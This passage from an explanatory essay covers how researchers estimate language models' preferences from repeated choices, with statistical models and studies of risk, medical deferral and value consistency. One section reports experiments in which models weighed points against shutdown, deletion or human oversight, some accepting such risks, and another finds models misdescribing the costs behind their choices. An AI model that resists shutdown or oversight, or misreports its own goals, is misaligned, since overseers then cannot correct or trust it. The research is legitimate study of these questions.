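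Passing such a test does not establish that frequency measures strength of preference. Suppose C′ is the task of sorting a list with one word fewer than C. The assistant might choose C′ every time because the comparison is easy, yet choose inconsistently between a proof and a poem that differ far more in utility. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a model in which the frequency also depends on how differentiated the two options are. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't include differentiation, so its estimate of the preference for sorting one word fewer would be enormous.

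### The unit of utility is the noise

Suppose one assistant has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for three options, and another has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 but twice as much noise. Both choose each option with the same frequency. Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that choices identify only the product of utility and a scale parameter, which rises as the noise falls. Researchers usually set this parameter to 1.

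If one assistant picks A 95% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the first may care more about its tasks or may just be less erratic, and we can't tell which from the frequencies. Within one assistant, ratios of utility differences are still meaningful if the noise is the same for every option, so repeated choices can show whether B is halfway between A and C without any lotteries. But the model doesn't guarantee that an assistant with B at the halfway point would also be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. An experimenter who can offer that gamble can use it as a separate measurement for comparison.

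### When one option always wins

As the noise shrinks to zero, the assistant always takes the best option, so its choice frequencies show only how it ranks the tasks. This is a problem for maximum likelihood, the usual estimation method, which finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If A beats B ten times out of ten, a larger utility difference always makes that result more probable, so the estimated difference goes to infinity.

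Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain exactly when this happens, using a condition that Lester Ford found in 1957. Finite estimates exist for all options unless the options can be split into two groups so that the first group won every comparison with the second. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from each option to every other. If A and B each beat the other sometimes but both always beat C, the experimenter can estimate the difference between A and B but not how far C lies below them. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that estimates fail to exist in Thurstone's model for the same reason.

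Researchers often get a finite answer by adding a regulariser, a term that penalises large utilities. Suppose the experimenter subtracts 0.1 times the squared difference in utility from the logarithm of the likelihood. If A wins ten times out of ten, the estimated difference is 2.8. With 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same ten wins give 4.7, as do 100 wins out of 100 under the original penalty. The choices show that A is better, but the size of the estimated difference comes from the penalty and the number of repetitions.

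Another remedy is to add a few invented choices so that each option wins at least once. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty in one analysis of language models and invented choices in another. Both remedies are reasonable for ranking options, but neither can recover the distance between options when the choices don't contain that information.

The comparisons must also link all the options. If the experimenter only offers A against B and C against D, she can estimate the difference within each pair but cannot compare A with C. Raising the utilities of both C and D by 10 would change none of the predicted frequencies. A chain of n − 1 pairs is enough to link n options, but it leaves no spare frequencies for testing the model. Even when all the options are linked, the estimates may not be finite, because some options may always win. *Generalized Results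 for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes an earlier result that, in designs that compare every pair, estimates are likely to exist if there are enough comparisons and the options are not too far apart in utility.

### Asking for more than one winner

A larger menu can reveal more with each question. If the assistant picks the best of four tasks, it ranks that task above the other three. If it also names the worst, its answers give the order of five of the six possible pairs, and a full ranking gives the order of all six.

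| Options on the menu | Pairs settled by the best | Pairs settled by best and worst | Pairs settled by a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 45 |

However, a single ranking is always transitive, so the experimenter can't use it to detect cycles in the assistant's choices from separate pairs. The 45 comparisons in a ranking of ten tasks also share ten draws of noise, so they provide less information about choice frequencies than 45 separate choices would.

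The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices under Luce's rule. The assistant chooses the best task from the whole menu, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the worths from the example, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. For A, C, B, it is 0.67 × 0.27, or about 18%.

The model gives different probabilities if the assistant ranks the tasks from worst to best. Suppose it picks the worst task first, again by Luce's rule, with 1/w in place of w so that its choice probabilities for pairs stay the same. The probability of the ranking A, C, B is now 0.24 × 0.88, or about 22%. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, found by a computer search that this discrepancy never exceeds 5 percentage points for three options, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment.

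In theory, though, the conflict is severe. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, proved that three plausible assumptions can hold together only if the agent is indifferent among all the options: choices and rankings come from the same random utilities, the agent ranks by independent successive choices, and a ranking has the same probability whether the agent builds it from the top or from the bottom. Yellott traces the conflict to the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed towards high values and so changes shape when reversed. Thurstone's normal noise is symmetric, so his model gives the same probabilities in both directions, but it does not treat a ranking as a series of independent choices.

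### Near-duplicates

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the shares of two options does not depend on what else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. An experimenter who knows each option's worth can therefore predict choices from any menu, but the property fails when two options are close substitutes.

Suppose the assistant chooses between proving a lemma (A) and writing a poem (B), with its usual shares of 73% and 27%. The experimenter adds B′, a poem on another subject, which the assistant likes as much as B. Luce's rule keeps the odds of A against each poem at 2.7 to 1, so A's share falls to 58% and each poem gets 21%. But an assistant that doesn't care about a poem's subject should still prove the lemma 73% of the time and divide the other 27% between the poems.

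The rule goes wrong because it gives each poem independent noise, and so a separate chance of beating A. If the noise is a passing mood for poetry, it should raise or lower the appeal of both poems together. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after a commuter who can drive or take one of two buses that differ only in colour. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, credits it to Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960.

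One fix is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and lets their noise be correlated. If the car and each bus are equally attractive, the formula in Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the car a share of 1/(1 + 2ᵏ), where k lies between 0 and 1. When k is 1, the noise is independent and the car gets a third. As k approaches 0, the buses become perfect substitutes and the car's share rises toward a half. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) proposes a more flexible model with correlated normal noise.

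An experimenter can't choose between these models by repeating a single menu. Betancourt points out that the experimenter has to add or remove options and see how the shares change. Otherwise, a low share for A may only mean that the menu happened to include several versions of its rival.

### Random rankings

We can ask whether some random utility model fits without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. If ties never occur, each draw of noise ranks the options. The assistant then behaves as if it drew a ranking at random before each choice and took the highest-ranked option on the menu. Block and Marschak proved that random utility models and probability distributions over rankings fit the same choice frequencies.

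They also found inequalities that these frequencies must satisfy. In the example with three tasks, the assistant chooses B 73% of the time when A is absent and 24% of the time when A is present. The difference is the probability that B beats C but loses to A, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%. This matches the Plackett-Luce calculation. The difference cannot be negative, because adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to come first.

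For larger sets, let q(x, M) be the probability that x ranks above everything else in the menu M and below everything outside it. We can calculate q by taking how often x is chosen from M, subtracting how often it is chosen from each menu that adds one option to M, adding back the frequencies for menus that add two, and so on. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that some distribution over rankings fits the frequencies from every menu if and only if no q calculated this way is negative.

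The corresponding test for best-worst choices is weaker. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) reported that similar inequalities were also sufficient for these choices, but Jean-Paul Doignon showed in 2023 that they are not sufficient when there are four or more options. *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations* (Colonius, 2024) recounts his result.

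Even when a distribution over rankings exists, the choice frequencies may not determine it. Three options have six rankings, whose probabilities add up to 1, so there are five unknowns. The three pairs give one independent frequency each and the full menu gives two, which is exactly enough to determine the distribution. Four options have 24 rankings and so 23 unknowns, but all their menus give only 17 independent frequencies.

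An example that Fishburn published in 1998 shows that different preferences can produce the same choice frequencies on every menu. Suppose the assistant ranks four tasks, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D on half of all days and as B, A, D, C on the other half. Compare this with an assistant that ranks them A, B, D, C on half of all days and B, A, C, D on the other half. Both always take A or B when either is available, choose evenly between A and B when both are, and choose evenly between C and D when those are the only options. The two cases differ only in whether the assistant prefers C to D on the days when it prefers A to B, and no single choice from a menu reveals both preferences.

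The resulting uncertainty can be large. In an example from Caradonna and Turansick (2026), *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, a town polls its voters on four transport policies. A quarter of voters rank them rail, buses, congestion pricing, bike lanes, and another quarter rank them buses, rail, bike lanes, congestion pricing. Three eighths are suburban commuters, who rank them rail, buses, bike lanes, congestion pricing. The remaining eighth rank them buses, rail, congestion pricing, bike lanes. Moving equal numbers of voters out of each of the first two groups and into each of the last two, or the reverse, changes none of the poll results. An analyst who knew the results for every possible menu could therefore conclude only that suburban commuters make up between 1/4 and 5/8 of voters. Caradonna and Turansick prove that any two distributions with the same choice frequencies differ only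 by a series of such swaps.

Turansick had earlier shown that the distribution over rankings is unique exactly when it contains no two rankings that put the same options in the top few places but order both those options and the remaining ones differently. With four or more options, an agent that holds every possible ranking some of the time violates this condition. An experimenter could rule out some rankings in advance, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) find that the fraction of rankings she can keep while guaranteeing a unique distribution rapidly approaches zero as the number of options grows.

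She can learn more by also asking for the worst option or for a full ranking. In Fishburn's example, an assistant asked for the best and worst of the four tasks would name A as best and D as worst, or B as best and C as worst, in the first case. In the second, it would name A as best and C as worst, or B as best and D as worst. A full ranking on each occasion would reveal the whole distribution, provided the assistant ranks tasks the same way it chooses among them.

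Lotteries offer another solution. Suppose the assistant always prefers A to C, but its utility for B, u(B), varies from day to day. The experimenter can recover the whole distribution of u(B) by offering B against lotteries between A and C and recording how often the assistant takes each lottery. In 2006 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved that, for any finite number of prizes, choice frequencies over lotteries determine a unique distribution of preferences if every preference the agent might have obeys expected utility.

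Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, studies preferences that violate independence, as in Allais's example. The distribution is still unique if the agent departs from expected utility only by giving extra or reduced weight to disappointing outcomes. Under weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight that adjusts its probability, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more.

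## How can an experimenter enlarge a small set of options?

With only three tasks, an experimenter can offer three pairs, and from the answers she can learn only how the assistant ranks the tasks. She can learn more by building new options from the same tasks, such as lotteries with the tasks as prizes, tasks with added drawbacks, or bundles of several tasks. If her options depend on uncertain events, she can also ask the assistant how likely it thinks those events are. Each method requires an assumption that the three original choices did not.

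### Halving the range with lotteries

Suppose the assistant prefers proving a lemma (A) to writing a poem (B), and writing a poem to sorting a list (C). With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the utility of B could be anything between 0 and 1. The experimenter offers B against a lottery that gives A with a 50% chance and otherwise C. If the assistant chooses B, u(B) is at least 0.5, and she raises the chance of A to 75% for the next question. If it takes the lottery, u(B) is at most 0.5, and she lowers the chance to 25%. Each answer halves the remaining range. If u(B) is in fact 0.7, the first five questions go like this:

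| Question | Chance of A in the lottery | Choice | Remaining range for u(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | B | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | Lottery | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 62.5% | B | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 68.75% | B | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 71.875% | Lottery | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

After ten answers the range is 1/1,024 wide, which is just under 0.001.

One early mistake can ruin the measurement. If the assistant carelessly takes the first lottery, every later lottery gives A a chance below 50%. It will then correctly choose B nine times in a row, and the experimenter will conclude that u(B) lies just below 0.5. She can guard against this by repeating questions, or by offering a fixed list of lotteries and looking for the point where the choices switch.

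The method assumes that the assistant maximises expected utility and believes the stated probabilities. An assistant that thinks A is less likely than stated, or that dislikes risk, will seem to value B more than it does. The experimenter can partly check for this with a fourth task, D. If lotteries between A and C give utilities of 0.7 for B and 0.85 for D, the assistant should also be indifferent between D and an even chance of A or B.

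When the outcomes are quantities, the experimenter can keep the lottery fixed and vary the sure option instead. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to play a hypothetical game. The models chose between a gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing, and a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers asked the question 50 times for each of the eleven payments, and used the answers to estimate each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as just as good as the gamble.

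The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 of 9.29 and GPT-5.6 of 9.49. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, but a sure 10 tokens over the gamble, has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, so GPT-5.6 was practically neutral towards risk. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk than the other recent models. Its certainty equivalent differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven questions together or separately.

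If GPT-4.1 maximises expected utility, its utility for 7.57 tokens is halfway between its utility for nothing and its utility for 20 tokens. But as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, a model might value every token equally and still want to avoid risk, and their experiment can't distinguish this from valuing each extra token less. They also found that many of the newest models treated each scenario as a purely numerical problem, whatever the good. Such a model gives stable answers, but the experimenter may learn more about how it does arithmetic than about how much it wants the good.

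In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) described financial portfolios by expected annual return and by standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies, and they varied both. Seventeen returns and ten standard deviations make 170 portfolios and 14,365 pairs. Twelve language models chose between the portfolios in hundreds of these pairs, answering with a single letter and no written reasoning.

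Buchanan and Foster assumed that a return of x percent has a utility of x − βx². If μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, its expected utility is

μ − β(μ² + σ²)

and a positive β means aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 14% and 40%. The second return is higher by 6, but μ² + σ² rises from 464 to 1,796. A model should therefore choose the riskier portfolio if its β is below 6/1,332, or about 0.0045. Many such choices, fitted with the logit rule, give an estimate of β. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could skip the sampling and read the strength of each choice from the model's internal scores.

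All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates of β from 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Qwen's estimate implies that it would choose the riskier portfolio in the example, while GPT-4o's estimate of 0.007 implies that it would choose the safer one. Most of these models were older than the risk-neutral models in the token experiment, where the GPT-4 models were also risk averse.

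However, the size of β depended on the wording. When Buchanan and Foster laid out the same portfolios more compactly, the estimate for Ministral fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.009 to almost zero. Asking for reasoning first lowered β in two of the four models they tried and raised it in the other two. When two portfolios had about the same estimated utility, the models with public weights chose based on the order of the options in 42% of cases, but they never did so when one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk.

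The quadratic formula is also an assumption. With a β of 0.011, utility peaks at a return of about 45%, so the formula implies that a model would prefer a 45% return to a 60% return. Buchanan and Foster treat it as an approximation. As a check, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose by the formula with β set to 0.0045, and their method recovered 0.0046 from pairs not in the training data. This shows that the method works on a model that follows the formula, but models without this training may not follow it.

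### Attaching a cost

An experimenter who can't offer credible lotteries can make the better option worse until the choice flips. Suppose she adds filing to task A, and the assistant switches to task B when the filing reaches 30 minutes. She then offers B and C and adds filing to B, and the assistant switches to C at 10 minutes. If every minute is equally unpleasant, the utility gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C. On a scale where u(C) is 0 and u(A) is 1, u(B) is therefore 10/40, or 0.25.

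She has found a distance without using probabilities, but she had to assume that the unpleasantness of filing grows steadily with time and doesn't depend on the task it accompanies. If it grew with the square of the time, the same two answers would give u(B) = 100/1,000 = 0.1. Researchers have used quantities in a similar way to estimate the rates at which language models would exchange one outcome for another.

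In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) built a game in which a language model names 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt sets the goal of maximising points but also states that choosing 3 brings pain of a certain intensity. In a version without pain or pleasure, each of the nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs.

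In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with consequences closer to a language model's own situation. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 brought reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a risk of deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. They ranked each consequence from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst or longest imaginable or, for deletion, a certainty) and asked eight models about each rank 50 times, for 550 answers per model and version.

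For each combination of model and consequence, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers that were 3. If the logarithm of the odds of choosing 3 is b₀ + b₁ × rank, the share crosses 50% at a rank of −b₀/b₁, which they called the switching point. For deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a switching point of 4.5. It accepted a 40% risk of deletion for one more point and turned down a 50% risk. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the point at any risk above zero.

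The rank had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations, and roughly two thirds of these had a switching point between 0 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues then sorted the combinations by the size and shape of the change:

| Category | Requirement | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Large, gradual change | 1 |
| Threshold | At least medium change, gradual or in one sharp step | 4 |
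| Weak | Significant change that meets neither standard | 17 |
| No trade-off | None of the above | 26 |

They counted only the first two categories, five combinations in all, as meaningfully coherent, and concluded that current models lack unified preferences.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the count makes it look. A model that always chooses 3 shows no trade-off, but it may consistently value a point more than avoiding any of the stated consequences, or it may just be following the instruction to maximise points. Either way, the experimenter learns only that the switching point lies beyond the range she tested.

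The categories also count some ordinary noise as incoherence. A change qualified as gradual or as a sharp step only if the share of 3s never reversed direction across the ten intervals between ranks. If a model's true chance of choosing 3 is 60% at one rank and 50% at the next, then with 50 answers at each, the observed shares will be in the wrong order about 13% of the time. An experiment with several such intervals will often contain a reversal. Seventeen combinations responded significantly to the rank but failed the stricter tests, some of them possibly by chance. The top category also required a gradual change, although an agent with fixed utilities and no noise would switch abruptly.

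Switching points are also hard to compare across consequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 1 for deletion and about 8 for oversight. Each shows how much of that consequence the model would accept for an extra point, but a 10% risk of deletion and eight tenths of "the longest oversight time imaginable" have no common unit. The researchers also couldn't carry out any of the consequences, so the model only stated what it would choose.

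A model might avoid shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from earning more points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against the explanation for that model. GPT-4o became more sensitive to oversight (its switching point fell from 7.3 to 3.8), although oversight shouldn't matter more when no rounds remain. For GPT-5, the effect of restricted capabilities was no longer significant, which the researchers took as partial support for the explanation. But the slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected 10 answers per rank instead of 50, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance.

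### Offering two tasks against two

An experimenter can compare distances without lotteries or costs if she can assign more than one task. Suppose the assistant would rather do A and C than B and D. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its tasks, then

u(A) + u(C) > u(B) + u(D)

and therefore u(A) − u(B) > u(D) − u(C). Ramsey drew the same conclusion from a preference between two bets on a half-believed proposition, one with A and C as prizes and the other with B and D. Here the assistant gets both tasks instead of an even chance of either, so the experimenter doesn't need to know any credences.

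Pairing different tasks doesn't help when there are only three. The possible bundles are AB, AC and BC, and any two of them share a task. The shared task cancels out, which leaves a comparison of single tasks that the experimenter has already made. She needs to add a fourth task or repeat tasks within a bundle. For example, two poems against one proof and one sorted list would test whether u(B) is above 0.5. Ten poems against seven proofs and three sorted lists would test whether it is above 0.7, if the assistant enjoyed the tenth poem as much as the first.

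That condition can fail when options are bundled. A second poem may be less attractive than the first, or a poem may be a welcome break after a proof. The bundle's value then differs from the sum of its parts' values, and the inequality above no longer follows.

Gambee (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, tested whether two language models' ratings of single tasks add up when tasks are combined. The models were GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten of the twelve tasks came from Anthropic's published tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. They were the five it most preferred, such as designing a water filter, and the five it least preferred, such as creating a lethal virus. The other two were "do nothing" and "do anything you like". Gambee first had the models choose between single tasks, then between sequences of two tasks. The models never carried out the tasks.

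Gambee fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each set of choices, giving "do nothing" a rating of zero. The ratings of sequences rose with the sums of their tasks' individual ratings, but the match was far from perfect. For GPT-5 mini, a straight line fitted to the results predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of more neutral tasks. Haiku rated "do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences made up of those same tasks. If ratings simply added, two tasks that are each better than nothing would be better still together. A small penalty for extra work could explain the difference.

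The choice of tasks made a correlation likely. Five of the twelve were seriously harmful, so a model that only avoided harm would rate sequences of two harmful tasks lowest, sequences of two harmless tasks highest and mixed sequences in between. A stricter test would look for the correlation among harmless tasks alone.

The response format also affected the ratings of single tasks. Gambee ran that part of the experiment twice, once with free text and once with a forced-choice format. Each task stayed on the same side of "do nothing" both times, but the distances differed substantially. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, so that run provided little information about how far apart those tasks were.

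### Asking for beliefs separately

When the assistant chose the bet on rain over the poem, the experimenter learned only that p > u(B), where p is the assistant's credence in rain. If the assistant reports p, the choice gives a numerical upper limit on u(B). The experimenter can then use any event for which the assistant reports a credence as a lottery, with that credence in place of a stated probability. This assumes that the assistant chooses according to the credences it reports.

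In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to medical diagnosis. They described a patient to a language model and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. Separately, they gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a diagnosis and, if so, what it would be. The model could therefore declare the patient ill or healthy, or defer the decision.

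They assumed that the model assigns a cost to each kind of error and to deferring. Let c(FP) be the cost of a false positive, which means declaring a healthy patient ill. Let c(FN) be the cost of a false negative, which means declaring an ill patient healthy, and let c(defer) be the cost of deferring. A correct diagnosis costs nothing. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

- ill: (1 − p) × c(FP)
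- healthy: p × c(FN)
- defer: c(defer)

The three actions stay the same, but their expected outcomes depend on p, the probability that the patient is ill, so each new value of p gives the model a new set of options. Suppose c(FP) = 1, c(FN) = 4 and c(defer) = 0.4. Declaring the patient healthy is better than deferring when 4p is below 0.4, which means p is below 0.1. Declaring the patient ill is better than deferring when 1 − p is below 0.4, which means p is above 0.6. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the model should defer.

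An experimenter can use these two thresholds to infer the relative sizes of c(defer), c(FP) and c(FN). The upper one gives c(defer)/c(FP) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the lower one gives c(defer)/c(FN) = 0.1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives c(FN)/c(FP) = 4. If the model could not defer, it would switch from "healthy" to "ill" at p = 0.2, where 4p = 1 − p. From that single threshold, the experimenter could still infer that a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, but could not infer anything about c(defer).

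Deferral helps only if the model defers for some patients but not others. If the loss from deferring were more than 0.8 in this example, the model would never defer, and its choices would only put a lower limit on that loss. If the model deferred for every patient with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, the loss from deferring would have to be less than 5% of the loss from either error. The experimenter then couldn't tell which error the model considered worse.

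Real choices are noisy, so Yamin and colleagues modeled them with the logit rule, taking an action's utility to be the negative of its expected cost. They set the scale of the noise to 1 and found the three costs that made the observed decisions most probable. Because these costs are measured in units of the noise, only the ratios between them are identified.

The four medical domains were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two used data from patient records and a health survey, and the other two used probability models that clinicians had specified. Yamin and colleagues then measured consistency, which they defined as the percentage of decisions that minimised expected cost, given the model's reported probability and a particular set of costs:

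| Model | With costs the model reported | With costs inferred from its choices | With inferred costs, after showing it its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs describe the decisions much better than the reported ones for every model except Llama, where the difference is small. Some advantage was inevitable, because Yamin and colleagues fitted the inferred costs to the same kind of decisions they then scored. A model that almost always defers, as some did, can also score highly, since a very low cost of deferring predicts nearly all its decisions. Averaged over the models, consistency with inferred costs ranged from 65% for colic to 87% for diabetes.

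When asked directly, the models generally gave a higher ratio of false-negative cost to false-positive cost than their choices implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't accurately describe the goals behind their decisions. But the prompt asked what the relative costs *should* be in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A model might answer that question sincerely and still decide by other costs, much as a person can believe she should save more than she does. Describing a specific patient before asking for the costs did not reliably close the gap between the stated and implied ratios.

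Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use and checked whether the inferred ratios matched. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many moved too little or too much. GPT-5's ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

The method depends most heavily on the reported probabilities. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted these probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. These checks cover random errors but not systematic ones. If a model always reported twice its real credence, the reported thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6 would correspond to credences of 0.05 and 0.3. Deferring would then cost 0.7 times as much as a false positive instead of 0.4 times, and a false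 negative would cost 14 times as much instead of four times.

The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt this assumption. When the models were shown the probabilities they had reported, they became more decisive and the inferred cost of deferring rose. Neither should have changed if the models were already basing their decisions on those probabilities. Either the models had not been relying on them, or seeing a number in the prompt changed how they weighed the costs.

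## What have choice experiments on language models found?

A researcher can ask a language model a hundred thousand questions, each in a new conversation so that no answer influences the next. With that many answers, the researcher can rank hundreds of outcomes instead of a handful. Later studies have followed the approach of *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models, the newest from late 2024.

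### The standard protocol

1. Write the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Others describe an asteroid impact, a new job or six hours of editing a novel.
2. Choose the pairs. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers asked each model about 8,965 of them, or 7%.
3. Show each pair in both orders. The prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer and allows only the answers "A" and "B".
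4. Repeat. Each model answered ten times in each order, which gives 20 answers per pair and about 180,000 in all.
5. Fit a random utility model. The researchers used Thurstone's, with a mean utility and an amount of noise for each outcome, so 1,000 parameters in total.
6. Test the fit on pairs that played no part in it. A prediction is correct if the outcome with the higher estimated utility is the one the model usually chose.

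The researchers picked the pairs in stages. They began with 500 random pairs, in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted the utilities. They then added batches of up to 500 more pairs, refitting the utilities after each batch. New pairs mostly came from the 10% of pairs with the closest estimated utilities, and from outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. They chose the held-out pairs for the final test at random.

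The prompt doesn't let a model declare a tie or decline to choose. It also doesn't specify the state of the rest of the world. A model that believes doctors can already cure cancer may assign little utility to "cancer has been cured", so two models' utilities could differ because their beliefs differ.

### Favouring one position

Showing both orders matters because many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When the sum was $10,000 or $1,000, it chose the same option in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses "always answer A" to express indifference in a forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in close cases. Averaging over the two orders turns either pattern into a 50–50 split, which the fitted model treats as a tie.

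However, a simple bias would produce the same pattern. Suppose the assistant from earlier sections follows the logit rule, and its utility for proving a lemma is 1 higher than for writing a poem. If position made no difference, it would choose the lemma 73% of the time. Suppose also that being listed first is worth an extra 2. The assistant then chooses the lemma 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. If the lemma's advantage were 5 instead of 1, the assistant would choose it at least 95% of the time in either order. A constant bias can therefore reverse the assistant's usual choice when the utilities are close, and has little effect when they are far apart, even though this assistant is never indifferent.

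Averaging 95% and 27% gives 61%, which understates the true preference of 73%. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that averaging improved predictions for held-out pairs, but it would have done so whether or not the bias expressed indifference.

Wang and colleagues instead estimated the bias itself, by adding a bonus for the first position to the Bradley-Terry model. They tested 20 models and reported the results in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Llama 3.3 (70B) favoured the first of two work tasks by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions by 284 points but the first of two work tasks by 196. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in either direction, compared with 230 for questions and 417 for work tasks among models that never reason first.

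### Do more capable models choose more consistently?

GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92% of its choices in held-out pairs, compared with 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. On average, 90% of GPT-4o's 20 answers to a question favoured the same outcome. The random model's average was 59%, which is what 20 tosses of a fair coin would produce.

Mazeika and colleagues then drew sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles. They report that fewer than 1% of sets were cyclic for the largest models, although the figure they give for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%. Choosing by coin flip would make 25% of sets cyclic.

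All these measures improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the fitted utilities. In the first version of the paper, they report that it had a correlation of 0.80 with decisiveness and −0.79 with the logarithm of the frequency of cycles. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

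The figures rule out random answers far more firmly than three tasks could. But 92% is easier to reach than it looks, because random pairs often contain one good outcome and one terrible one. Suppose a model only sorted the outcomes into three equal groups (good, neutral and bad) and chose at random within a group. About two thirds of all pairs would combine outcomes from different groups. An observer could predict all of those choices and half of the rest, or 83% in total. The trend with capability is also ambiguous. A small model may answer inconsistently because it has no stable preferences, or because it struggles to follow a question with two labelled options.

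Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models chose which of two questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the frequency of cycles was −0.67. The researchers showed each pair in one random order, so a strong position bias alone could create cycles. They therefore repeated the calculation without the six models whose bias was 200 points or more. A model with a 200-point bias chooses one position 76% of the time when the options are equally good. The correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For work tasks, removing seven models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

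Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the concern is that someone could exploit a model's contradictory answers. The full results are less convincing as evidence of how models rank tasks, because always picking the first option doesn't show any ranking. But the six models removed from the question experiment include four of the six least capable, and narrowing the range of capability tends to weaken a correlation even when the trend is real.

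### What the lotteries establish

Even perfectly consistent choices among 500 outcomes would determine only the order of their utilities, not the distances between them. The first version of *Utility Engineering* wrongly stated that complete and transitive preferences determine utilities apart from the zero and the unit, which Mazeika and colleagues corrected in the conference version. They derived the distances from an assumption about noise in the choices and used lotteries to check those distances.

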